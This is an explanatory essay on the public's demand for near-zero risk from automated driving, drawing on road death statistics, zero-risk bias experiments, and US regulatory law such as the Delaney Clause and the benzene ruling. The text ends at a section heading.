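# Why the public asks for near-zero risk from new technologies: the case of automated driving

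## What does it mean to demand zero risk from a new technology?

Demanding zero risk from a new technology means judging it by whether it can do harm at all, and giving little weight to whether it does less harm than what it would replace. Automated driving is a good case for studying this demand because it would replace human driving, which kills many people, and governments count those deaths fairly carefully.

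On 20 December 2025, a fire at a San Francisco power substation cut electricity to about 130,000 homes and businesses and darkened the traffic signals in a third of the city. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes how robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, responded. The cars treated each dead signal as a four-way stop and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before going on. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so cars sat at dark junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Videos of them spread, local news ran the story, and a city supervisor called for a hearing. No Waymo crashed or injured anyone. Slotkin adds that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers, and that those deaths did not make the news.

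The figure of 115 deaths a day fits 2022 and 2023 but is a little old. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for road safety, estimates 2,950 deaths for December 2025, or about 95 a day, in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026). The point about the news also needs some qualification. Local papers report fatal crashes one at a time, and the national total gets a story when the government releases it, as in Claims Journal's *US Traffic Deaths Fall in First Half of 2026* (2026).

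Not every mishap involving an automated car becomes news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) covers 75 such incidents between 2014 and early 2025, which drew 565 media reports, or seven to eight each. The incident database behind that count relies on the media. From 2019 on, it never gained more than four of these incidents in a month, while California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) registered up to 22 collisions a month. The two monthly counts hardly rose and fell together. Novelty also draws coverage. When the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2026) tracked two years of European articles on autonomous vehicles, one of the main peaks came from Elon Musk's announcement of the Tesla Cybercab.

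The contrast is less clear-cut than Slotkin makes it, but much of it still holds. A politician called for a hearing after a standstill that injured nobody, but politicians do not call for one after an ordinary day's road deaths.

### Road deaths with human drivers

NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, 6.7% fewer than in 2024. Its newest figure, from *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 16,750 deaths for January to June 2026. That is about 93 a day, or 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles, the second-lowest rate the agency has recorded for the first half of a year.

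Traffic death totals differ by source. NHTSA counts a death only if it occurs within 30 days of a crash on a public road. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 18,460 deaths for the same six months, a tenth more than NHTSA's total.

WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026) puts road deaths worldwide at 1.16 million in 2025, roughly 3,200 a day, and lists road injury as the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29. Older WHO pages still give 1.19 million, and Health Policy Watch reports that the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated 1.34 million for 2023. The uncertainty about the world total is several times the number of people killed on US roads each year.

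### Risk and its units

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and multiplying the two gives the expected harm. If a machine has one chance in 1,000 each year of killing one person, and one chance in a million of killing 1,000 people, each possibility adds 0.001 expected deaths a year, though few people would feel the same about both. A risk can also exist before it has caused any harm. The Waymos that stopped in the blackout hurt nobody, but a car that blocks a dark junction could delay an ambulance, so a hearing on the matter was reasonable.

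Whether a crash is counted depends on its severity. Fortune (2015) reported on a University of Michigan study in which self-driving cars had 9.1 crashes per million miles, against 1.9 for ordinary cars. But test fleets report minor crashes, while private drivers often don't report a dented bumper. When researchers compared crashes of similar severity, self-driving cars had the lower rate.

Current work is more careful about this. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026; ADS stands for automated driving system) codes crashes by whether an airbag went off or a vehicle was towed because it could no longer drive. For the automated car itself, a tow is not taken as evidence that the car was disabled, so the crash report has to show that separately.

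Whether a new technology reduces risk can depend on whether risk is measured per mile, per trip or per year. Suppose a person makes 1,000 car trips a year of 10 miles each, at the 2025 American death rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles. A new robotaxi service halves the rate per mile, but because it is cheap and restful, the person moves further out of town and now makes 1,500 trips of 20 miles. Their risk of death halves per mile, stays the same per trip and rises by half per year.

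| Unit | Own car | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100 million miles | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| Deaths per 100 million trips | 11 | 11 |
| Deaths per 100,000 such people per year | 11 | 16.5 |

The robotaxi is half as risky per mile, equally risky per trip, and 50% riskier per person per year. All three rows are correct. The rate per mile is useful for comparing drivers, and the rate per person is useful to a health ministry that wants to know how many people will die.

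The number of deaths and the death rate can diverge in the same way in real data. From April to June 2020, early in the pandemic, NHTSA counted 9,164 road deaths, almost the same number as in those months of 2019. The rate per mile rose by 31% because Americans drove about a quarter less. The difference is smaller in the WHO figures. According to iRAP's *WHO new data*, the number of road deaths fell by 9% between 2011 and 2025, while deaths per head of population fell by 21%.

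### Three standards

A society deciding whether to allow a risky technology could apply any of three standards. It could require that the technology cause no harm, that it cause less harm than what people use now, or that its harm stay below a tolerable level fixed in advance. Each standard sets the acceptable risk, the level of risk at which people, or a law, will allow an activity.

Suppose a new gas heater leaks carbon monoxide very rarely, but would kill 80 people a year in a country where every home had one. Two countries of equal size are considering whether to allow it. The heaters now in use kill 400 people a year in the first country and 20 in the second. Regulators' rules in both countries treat up to 100 deaths a year from home heating as tolerable.

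| Standard | First country (400 deaths now) | Second country (20 deaths now) |
|---|---|---|
| No harm at all | Refuse | Refuse |
| Less harm than the status quo | Allow | Refuse |
| No more than 100 deaths a year | Allow | Allow |

The heater is the same throughout, but no two standards agree on it in both countries. Each standard has a weakness. Refusing the heater in the first country would lead to 320 more deaths a year, which the no-harm standard does not count. Nobody could show that a product meets that standard either, since no finite amount of testing proves that a probability is zero. Under the status quo comparison, the verdict depends on how dangerous things already are, so a product passes more easily where existing risks are high. The fixed limit requires somebody to choose the number, and it can rule out a product that would save lives. A heater that killed 120 people a year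 would fail in the first country although it would save 280.

Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), the association of American state highway safety offices, argues for judging automated cars against the status quo. In a statement on GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people have expected automated vehicles to be "flawless" while accepting a human record of more than 36,000 deaths a year, and asks for "progress, not perfection". The research found that Waymo vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. That comparison already sets the severity of the crashes counted, which is police-reportable, and the unit of risk, which is crashes per mile.

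People also talk about human driving in terms of zero deaths. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said of the 2025 figures that all road deaths are preventable and "none are acceptable". The American transport secretary, Sean Duffy, called one death on the roads "one too many" in a statement carried in Roads & Bridges' *Fewer People Are Dying on U.S. Roads, but One Dangerous Habit Persists*. Neither proposes to stop people driving until deaths reach zero, so for human driving zero is a goal to work towards. The puzzle concerns zero as a condition that a new technology must meet before it may start or continue operating.

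### Who demands it, and how anyone would know

The "we" who expect flawless machines in Adkins's statement and Slotkin's essay could be survey respondents, people deciding whether to ride, or officials who write and enforce rules. These groups can want different things, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Economists call what people say they would accept their stated preference. For instance, researchers ask how much safer than a human driver an automated car would have to be before respondents would allow it on the road. Respondents don't have to act on their answers, and many have never ridden in such a car. But surveys can include everyone, including the pedestrians and cyclists who bear some of the risk without ever buying a ride.

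Revealed preference is what people's behaviour shows they accept. In late 2025, CBS News reported that Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to the company. Either those riders did not demand zero risk or they believed the risk was zero, and the number of rides doesn't show which. Because riders choose to use the service, the figure is also compatible with most residents refusing ever to ride.

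Claims about what laws and officials demand need a third kind of evidence: permits, regulations and orders. California does not require zero risk, since it lets driverless cars carry paying passengers. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules adopted in 2026 that set standards for remote staff, give the state more enforcement tools, and require companies to meet safety readiness criteria and report more data. Under these rules a company may run some risk, and the state may step in when it judges the risk too high.

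California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, one day after NHTSA published its count of 16,750 deaths. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones and posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". No one was hurt in another incident that contributed to the order, in which a Waymo appeared to try to get past a police traffic break on Interstate 280 (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*).

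The DMV could have issued the order while accepting some risk from Waymo, although the dates make it look more like a demand for zero risk. The agency acted on a probability of harm to road workers, after restrictions in May had failed to cure the same fault. However, the reasons the spokesperson gave include no comparison with how often human drivers enter closed lanes, which the status quo comparison would require. Waymo then went further than the order, which binds it only in California. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them.

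### Supervised systems and driverless cars

An automated vehicle is any vehicle whose software does the driving for part or all of a trip. In a supervised system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, the software steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. A driverless car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, operates with no human responsible for driving. On the 0-to-5 scale from the standards body SAE International, supervised systems are Level 2 and today's robotaxis are Level 4. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions and a human must take over when it signals.

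A crash under a supervised system is a joint failure of software and person. Even modest driver assistance leads people to watch the road less, as *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026) points out, yet they must be ready to take control when the software reaches its limits. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to blame or to take over, so its crashes are more direct evidence about the software and the company that runs it. The two kinds of car also drive in different conditions. The driver of a supervised car chooses when to switch the system on, often on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway, while a robotaxi has to deal with whatever its service area contains. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) therefore looks for crash patterns in each group separately.

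Many accounts do not distinguish supervised systems from driverless ones. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the crash of a Tesla Model S in 2016 as the first recorded death "involving a self-driving car". The car was on Autopilot and failed to detect a truck crossing its path, and its owner died. Autopilot was a supervised system, so counting the death against driverless cars attributes it to the wrong technology. The opposite error can also occur, when a company that sells supervised systems uses the good reputation of robotaxis to its advantage.

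Musk made Slotkin's argument years before Slotkin did, but about a semi-autonomous car rather than a self-driving one. In May 2018 he complained that a Tesla crash that caused a broken ankle was front-page news while some 40,000 deaths a year on American roads got almost no coverage. Jalopnik's *The Problem Isn't Media Coverage Of Semi-Autonomous Car Crashes* replied that the crash involved Autopilot and called his comparison questionable. The comparison was questionable at least because he set the deaths from some three trillion miles of driving against a single crash, without giving any mileage for Autopilot.

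California issues separate permits for different kinds of automated driving. A paper from the California Assembly lists 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver on board, six with a permit to test without one, and one with a permit for a Level 3 car. Test fleets in the state drove more than nine million miles in the year to November 2025, a little under half of them without a driver. A crash rate for all the test fleets therefore combines cars with and without a person at the wheel.

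## Why do people pay more to remove a risk than to reduce it by the same amount?

Many people will pay more to cut a risk from 5% to zero than from 10% to 5%, although both cut it by five percentage points. A zero-risk preference means valuing the complete removal of a risk above an equal or larger reduction that leaves some of it in place. People who consider this a mistake call it zero-risk bias. It is the closest thing psychologists have measured to the standard of no harm, under which both countries rejected the new gas heater. They have measured it mostly with gambles, household chemicals and polluted water, and hardly at all with cars.

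### Certainty in gambles

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which people often violate expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice. In that theory a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so a one-percentage-point change in probability counts the same anywhere between 0 and 100%. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky gave 72 people a version of these choices, with prizes in Israeli pounds.

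| Choice | Option | Outcomes | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| First | B | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| Second | C | 33% chance of 2,500, 67% chance of nothing | 83% |
| Second | D | 34% chance of 2,400, 66% chance of nothing | 17% |

Removing a 66% chance of winning 2,400 pounds from both A and B gives C and D, so anyone who prefers B to A should also prefer D to C. Most people instead chose B over A and C over D. In both choices, the safer option gives up a 33% chance of an extra 100 pounds to lower the chance of winning nothing by one percentage point. Most people accepted that trade when it lowered the chance from 1% to zero, but not when it lowered it from 67% to 66%. Kahneman and Tversky called this the certainty effect, meaning that people give certain outcomes more weight than merely probable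 ones.

The same paper has an example closer to safety. Kahneman and Tversky described an insurance policy to 95 Stanford students. The customer pays half the usual premium. If the damage happens, there is an even chance that the customer pays the other half and the company covers the loss, and an even chance that the customer gets the premium back and bears the loss. Four in five students turned down this offer to halve the risk for half the price, though under expected utility theory, anyone who finds ordinary insurance just about worth its price should prefer this policy. Yet a burglar alarm or a new set of tyres is insurance of this kind, since it lowers the probability of a loss without eliminating it.

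*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) describes a Russian roulette problem in which a player can pay to have one bullet removed from the gun. Most people would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three. Expected utility theory predicts the opposite, because a player who still faces three bullets is more likely to die and so has less use for savings. Zeckhauser and Sunstein suspect that the thought of one's own death widens the gap beyond the effect of the probabilities alone.

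### A formula for the weights

Prospect theory describes these choices by replacing each probability p with a decision weight w(p). Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave the weight a formula:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ equals 1, the weight equals the probability, as in expected utility theory. When γ is below 1, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a γ of 0.69 for losses, the median among a small group of graduate students. With that value, three cuts of five percentage points, each from a different starting probability, remove very different amounts of weight.

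| Cut in risk | Weight before | Weight after | Weight removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 0 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.111 |
| 10% to 5% | 0.170 | 0.111 | 0.059 |
| 55% to 50% | 0.486 | 0.454 | 0.032 |

The cut to zero counts for almost twice as much as the cut from 10% to 5%, and for more than three times as much as the cut in the middle of the scale.

The formula describes a pattern without explaining it. It is also least reliable for the risks involved in safety decisions, because the students judged gambles with chances of 1% or more, and the risks that regulators argue over are thousands of times smaller. Kahneman and Tversky remarked in 1979 that people either overweight very unlikely events or ignore them, which no smooth curve can show.

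### Insect spray and toilet cleaner

The first large test with products was *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1987). Interviewers stopped about 1,500 people at a shopping mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina, and handed them a bottle of insect spray or toilet bowl cleaner with a fictitious brand and a realistic label. They explained that each product caused two kinds of injury, each occurring 15 times for every 10,000 bottles sold. For households without small children, the spray's injuries were poisoning by inhalation and through the skin. The interviewers then asked shoppers how much more than the current price ($10 for the spray, $2 for the cleaner) they would pay for an equally effective but less dangerous version.

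Viscusi and colleagues asked about several sizes of risk reduction, so they could calculate how much people would pay for each successive step. The figures are the average extra dollars per bottle people would pay to cut the risk of each of the two injuries by five in 10,000.

| Step (injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles) | Spray, no small children | Spray, small children | Cleaner, no small children | Cleaner, small children |
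|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 10 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| 10 to 5 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 5 to 0 | 2.41 | 5.71 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

Economic theory predicts that the values in each column will fall with each step, because people who have already bought some safety are a little poorer and have less left to gain. The values do fall from the first step to the second, but they jump at the last step, which removes the remaining risk. Parents would pay $18.09 for a harmless version of a $10 spray, and more than half of the extra $8.09 was for removing the last third of the risk.

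The weighting formula explains only part of the jump in value at the last step. For a single injury at these probabilities, it makes the last step worth about 1.6 times the one before it, but the shoppers valued it at four to eleven times as much. The formula also makes the middle step worth slightly more than the first, whereas the shoppers valued it at far less. Something besides the weighting curve must have affected their valuations, although their answers were hypothetical.

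### The two landfills

Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993) tested whether people who know the subject or make the rules choose the same way. For *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, they mailed a questionnaire to state and federal legislators, judges, chief executives of oil and chemical companies, economists, environmentalists and experts on hazardous waste policy. One question described two cities with leaking landfills. The larger city, with two million people, could expect eight cases of cancer a year from its landfill, and the smaller, with one million, could expect four. There was enough money for only one of three clean-up plans.

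| Plan | Cases left in larger city | Cases left in smaller city | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up both landfills partly | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Clean up the smaller city's landfill completely | 6 (second version: 7) | 0 | 6 (second version: 5) |
| Concentrate on the larger city | 3 | 3 | 6 |

In the version where every plan prevented six cases, 18% of respondents ranked the complete clean-up first. That is fewer than the third expected from random choice, and choosing it caused no extra cases. The other version gives stronger evidence of bias, because there the complete clean-up leads to one extra case of cancer every year. Baron and colleagues counted anyone who did not rank it last as showing the bias, and by that measure 42% of respondents showed it. Only 11% ranked it first, so most of the 42% must have ranked it in the middle or level with another plan.

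Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the bias most often, and economists and waste experts least. The researchers had expected professional training to reduce the bias, and it seems to have done so. But the samples were poor. Only 9% of the legislators replied, compared with 45% of the judges, and people who return a long questionnaire about waste probably care more about the subject than those who don't.

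### When the preference weakens

Much of the later work is Japanese. Nakayachi (1998), in *An examination of zero-risk effect in willingness to pay for protective actions*, asked 144 undergraduates what they would pay for measures that would leave 800, 400 or no deaths. As in the American result, they would pay more to go from 400 deaths to none than from 800 to 400. It made no difference whether the question was worded in terms of lives saved or deaths.

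A year later, a small change in the question made the effect disappear. In Nakayachi (1999), *The effects of the process of risk reduction*, people valued measures against an imaginary earthquake. They showed the same preference for zero when a single action brought the deaths to zero. When reaching zero took a series of separately priced actions, they valued the first action most and the later ones less. Nakayachi (2000), *Do People Actually Pursue Risk Elimination in Environmental Risk Management?*, found a result in between for cancer caused by dioxin. People paid more for the final step to zero than for either of the two steps before it, but barely half what they paid for the first step.

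The rise in what people will pay for the final step, which removes the risk, is therefore fairly dependable, but the amount varies. The Greensboro shoppers would pay more for the final step than for the first in three of four groups, and the same in the fourth. Nakayachi's undergraduates also valued the final step above the first, but the people he asked about dioxin valued it far below. People who are asked to pay for each reduction in turn seem to lose interest as the risk shrinks. The preference for removing a risk also appears more often in abstract puzzles than in concrete tasks, and it weakens when people must divide a health risk among others, because they then consider fairness too.

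How the starting point is described also matters. In *Framing effects in the evaluation of multiple risk reduction*, Ritov, Baron and Hershey (1993) offered people a choice between a large cut in one risk and smaller cuts in two, with the same total reduction. When the risks were described as losses relative to an ideal of no risk, more people were indifferent, which is arithmetically correct because the totals were equal. When the cuts were described as gains relative to current risk levels, people preferred to cut both risks equally, unless one could be reduced to zero.

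### Shares, feelings and worry

One explanation is that people think in proportions. A cut from 5% to 0 seems larger than a cut from 10% to 5% because it removes all of the risk rather than half. The experiments that Bartels (2006) reviews support this, because people choosing between programmes considered the share of an endangered group that each would save as well as the number of people. The landfill question shows how this could mislead people. The partial clean-up removes 50% of the cancers in each city, while the complete clean-up removes 100% in the smaller city and, in the worse version, 12.5% in the larger. Adding these percentages gives 100 for the partial clean-up and 112.5 for the complete one. Percentages from cities of different sizes should not be added, but doing so leads to the answer that some respondents gave. Proportions cannot fully explain the preference, since the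 spray buyers who valued the step from 10 to 5 below the step from 15 to 10 were paying less to remove a larger share of the remaining risk (half, as against a third).

Zeckhauser and Sunstein favour an explanation they call probability neglect. When an outcome stirs strong feelings, people focus on it and give little thought to how likely it is. They draw on an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of a $20 penalty, or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock.

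| What people would pay to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The weighting formula gives probabilities of 1% and 99% weights of about 0.04 and 0.95, a ratio of 24. The ratio for the cash answers is fairly close, at 18, but the ratio for the shock answers is below 1.5. To someone who held both shock prices, cutting the chance of a shock from 99% to 1% would be worth $3, and removing the last percentage point would be worth $7. Probability neglect therefore leads to a preference for zero risk without any special liking for zero, because if all chances of a shock feel much alike, only eliminating the chance is worth paying for.

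Zeckhauser and Sunstein tested the idea on a real regulatory question, the limit on arsenic in drinking water. They asked Harvard law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000, and gave half of them a gruesome description of the cancer. With the plain description, the mean payment was $241 for the larger risk and $59 for the smaller. With the gruesome one, the means were $250 and $212. The weighting formula predicts that, at such small probabilities, a risk ten times as large should weigh about five times as much. Again, the answers were near the prediction, but only with the plain description. The four groups had only 67 students in total, too few for firm conclusions, as was an earlier round at the University of Chicago.

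In another class, the two researchers asked how much money students would demand to accept a shock, under rules that made an honest answer their best choice. The median demand for a shock that same day was $50, whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance of happening. The groups were again small, with 12 and 23 students.

Worry is a third possible explanation, and it overlaps with neglect. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue in *Risk as Feelings* that the emotion a person feels when deciding influences the choice, whereas most theories include only a calculation of likelihood and value. On this view, eliminating a risk brings relief, while halving it still leaves people something to worry about. In *Determinants of Priority for Risk Reduction*, Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther (2000) surveyed 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 people from outside the field.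 How much individuals wanted done about risks depended largely on how much they worried. Worry depended heavily on how probable they thought the harm was, and the experts thought it less probable.

An insurance experiment with large sums of real money suggests that worry carries probability into decisions less sensibly than that. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012), many people would pay nothing to insure against a very unlikely loss, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Kahneman and Tversky had noticed the same split between ignoring unlikely events and overweighting them. When the odds were vague, worry explained what people paid much better than estimated probability did, and a thousandfold increase in the chance of loss hardly changed the amount. Perhaps people worry once they think a loss could happen to them, but worry no more as it becomes likelier.

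Viscusi and colleagues took their results as evidence against relief as the cause. If shoppers wanted peace of mind, a bottle with no dangers should have been worth more than the two separate improvements combined, since removing only one danger leaves a bottle that can still injure. On average it was worth about the same. They concluded that people pay a premium for eliminating each hazard, and suspected that this is because people overestimate small probabilities. A shopper who imagines 15 injuries as 50, but understands zero correctly, will overpay to reach zero. Ritov and colleagues, however, found that people were even keener to eliminate a risk when another risk would also be eliminated. These results are in tension, so it is unclear whether people are paying partly for a general sense of safety.

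### Being done with a risk

This preference may be more reasonable than it seems, because living with a risk is a burden beyond the expected harm. A family with a gas heater might face a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of carbon monoxide poisoning. They pay for an annual inspection, buy an alarm, and sometimes get up at night to check its battery. They would still do all of this with a heater that halved the danger, but not with an electric one, so they are right to value removing the last half of the risk more than the first. Viscusi and colleagues include anxiety and the effort of thinking about odds among their reasons for a certainty premium, and they say that paying to avoid anxiety can be quite rational.

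Reducing a risk also leaves people in doubt about how large it is. That 1 in 10,000 is an estimate, perhaps from a laboratory test, and it could be ten times too low. A family that takes the gas out of the house no longer needs to decide whom to believe. Raue and Schneider (2019), in *Psychological Perspectives on Perceived Safety*, describe choosing the zero-risk option as a rule of thumb that people use to simplify hard decisions, and it saves a busy family time and effort.

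Some evidence fits this defence. Ritov and colleagues found that people valued eliminating a risk less if its source was still there, which makes sense if they were thinking about having to keep watch. The defence could also apply to the landfill question, since a city with a clean landfill could perhaps stop testing its wells, although the question doesn't mention wells. It fits the spray result badly. A bottle that can no longer poison by inhalation but can still poison through the skin has to stay on the high shelf, and shoppers paid the premium anyway. The defence also cannot explain why a gruesome description should narrow the difference in how people respond to two risks that take the same effort to watch.

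The defence of paying more to remove a risk applies only when the risk can be removed, and no maker of driving software can promise that. Nakayachi (1998), in *How Do People Evaluate Risk Reduction When They Are Told Zero Risk Is Impossible?*, found that people offered to pay less for the same reduction when they learned that zero risk was impossible. At least in a questionnaire, learning that some risk would remain did not lower their trust in the agency managing it.

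### Zero risk in American law

In 1958, Congress wrote this preference for eliminating risk into food law. The Delaney Clause barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, regardless of the dose or the additive's benefits.

The Delaney Clause became harder to apply as chemical tests improved. In the 1950s chemists could detect contaminants in parts per million. Within a few decades they could detect parts per billion and then parts per trillion, so a food that counted as free of a carcinogen in 1958 might be found to contain one in 1985, even though the food had not changed. The FDA tried to disregard the smallest risks, but in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987) a federal appeals court ruled that it could not do so under a similar clause for colourings. The agency estimated the lifetime cancer risk from one of the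 dyes in that case at 1 in 19 billion.

The Delaney Clause could do harm when applied to pesticides. It covered residues that became concentrated in processed food, but older pesticides, approved before anyone had tested them properly, often stayed on sale. The National Research Council pointed out in 1987 that the clause could keep out a new pesticide with a minute risk while farmers went on using a more dangerous one. A comparison with the status quo would have let the new one in. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 moved pesticide residues from the clause to a standard of "reasonable certainty that no harm will result", which tolerates a negligible risk. The clause still applies to additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA applied it to Red No. 3, a dye that causes cancer in male rats by a mechanism that, the agency says, does not occur in humans.

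The Supreme Court read another statute the opposite way. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) held that no level of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so it cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, on the principle that exposure should be as low as feasible. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Court struck the limit down. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". His examples included driving a car, which carries risks but which few people would call unsafe. The agency first had to show that a risk was significant. As a rough guide, Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying was plainly not significant, while a reasonable person might well think one in a thousand was. OSHA then estimated the number of deaths and in 1987 set the same limit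 of 1 part per million. The Court's requirement delayed the limit by seven years without changing it, but it did make the agency state the expected benefit.

Congress created Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste, in the same year as the benzene decision. It did so largely in response to Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State with buried chemical waste. Zeckhauser and Sunstein recount that residents were no less alarmed after the local health department publicised studies finding little evidence of harm. In their view, the law that followed was not based on careful thought about how likely the harm was.

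Baron and colleagues thought their landfill answers showed a psychological basis for Superfund's complete clean-ups, which critics say waste money that could reduce more risk elsewhere. In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton examined 130 sites and found that the target levels of risk depended largely on politics and on biases in how regulators perceived risk. The regulators did not distinguish between dangers to people living at a site now and dangers to people who might hypothetically live there one day. But the biases that Viscusi and Hamilton name are anchoring, in which a first figure pulls later judgments towards it, and availability, in which risks that come easily to mind seem larger, and neither is a preference for zero risk.

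Another possible motive is the wish to hold polluters responsible for their own waste. In the hazardous waste questionnaire, 51% of respondents preferred that a company clean up its own harmless site rather than spend the same money on someone else's dangerous one. This motive alone could have led to Superfund's thorough clean-ups.

### When the new thing brings its own risk

Nearly all of these experiments offer to reduce or remove a risk that people already bear. A new technology removes part of an old risk but adds a new one, and it is much less clear how people combine the two.

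There is little evidence on added risks. Viscusi and colleagues also asked their shoppers about a cheaper product that caused 16 injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles instead of 15. Between 62% and 77% of them, depending on the product, said they would not take it at any discount. Those who named a price wanted at least six times as much for each added injury as they had offered for each one avoided. In pretests with five added injuries, almost everyone refused. Ritov and colleagues also found that people were less willing to buy something that slightly raised two risks than something that raised one risk by a comparable larger amount.

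The weighting formula can illustrate how this could apply to a car. The driver in the earlier example, with 1,000 trips of 10 miles a year, runs a yearly risk of death of about 11 in 100,000. Suppose that an automated car halves this familiar risk to 5.5 but adds 3 in 100,000 from failures that no human driver would commit. The total falls to 8.5, so the driver is safer. But if the driver weighs the two risks separately, halving the old risk removes a weight of about 0.00070 while the new risk adds about 0.00076, and the car looks worse. If the driver thinks of a single risk of dying in a car, the weight falls from 0.00185 to 0.00155 and the car looks better. The exact figures are unreliable because these probabilities lie far below any that Tversky and Kahneman tested, but the reversal does not depend on them. It comes from counting a software failure as a separate hazard, which people are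 more likely to do with a danger that they dread or cannot control.

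## Why are some risks judged more strictly than others?

People tolerate risks from skiing that they would not tolerate from a food preservative. In 1969, Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to calculate how large this difference was. His estimate is still famous, but his data could not support it. Later researchers asked people directly and found that their judgments depend on how much they dread a risk, how unfamiliar it is, what benefits they see, and who runs the technology.

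### Starr's accident statistics

Starr (1969), in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, assumed that a society reaches, through trial, error and correction, an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its deaths. If so, accident records show what risks people accept, and there is no need to ask them. This is revealed preference applied to a whole country. Starr estimated the risk of death from several common activities and the benefit of each in dollars per person, then plotted one against the other.

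*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) tests three conclusions that Chauncey Starr drew about acceptable risk. The first is that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The second is that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes about eight times the risk acceptable. The third is that people seem to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease.

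Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data and got different results. Starr based his cube law partly on miners, whose accident rates rose with about the third power of their wages. But most of a wage pays for the work itself rather than the risk. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour for the work, the accident rate rose in simple proportion to the remainder. In an invented example, pay rises from $2.50 to $3.50 an hour. The whole wage grows by a factor of 1.4, whose cube is about 2.7, while the part above $2.00 triples. A roughly threefold rise in the accident rate would fit either rule.

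The factor of 1,000 was the gap between Starr's curve for voluntary activities and his curve for involuntary ones. The involuntary curve rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had no benefit figure for natural hazards and placed that point arbitrarily. Otway and Cohen left it out and found that involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit, and voluntary risk with the power of 1.8. The curves therefore cross, and no single ratio separates them. With those exponents, a gap of 1,000 at one level of benefit disappears when the benefit is about five times as large.

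Changing a single debatable figure could also move the curves. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while Otway and Cohen reached about $100 by another reasonable method. Counting cars among the involuntary risks is also odd, since most drivers would say they choose to drive. Starr attached caveats to his results, but people who cited him often left them out.

Starr assumed that the risks people live with are ones society has judged acceptable, and this assumption is harder to repair than his curves. People may live with a risk because they don't know its size or have no alternative. Starr noticed that car travel spread as it became safer, and took the level at which the risk settled as society's judgment. Otway and Cohen replied that incomes had roughly quadrupled while car travel grew about sevenfold, so car travel may have spread because more people could afford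 cars.

Liu, Wang and Vincent point out in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* that the assumption implies a driverless car becomes acceptable once it is as safe as human drivers, provided its benefits are at least as great. That follows only if people accept the current number of road deaths.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

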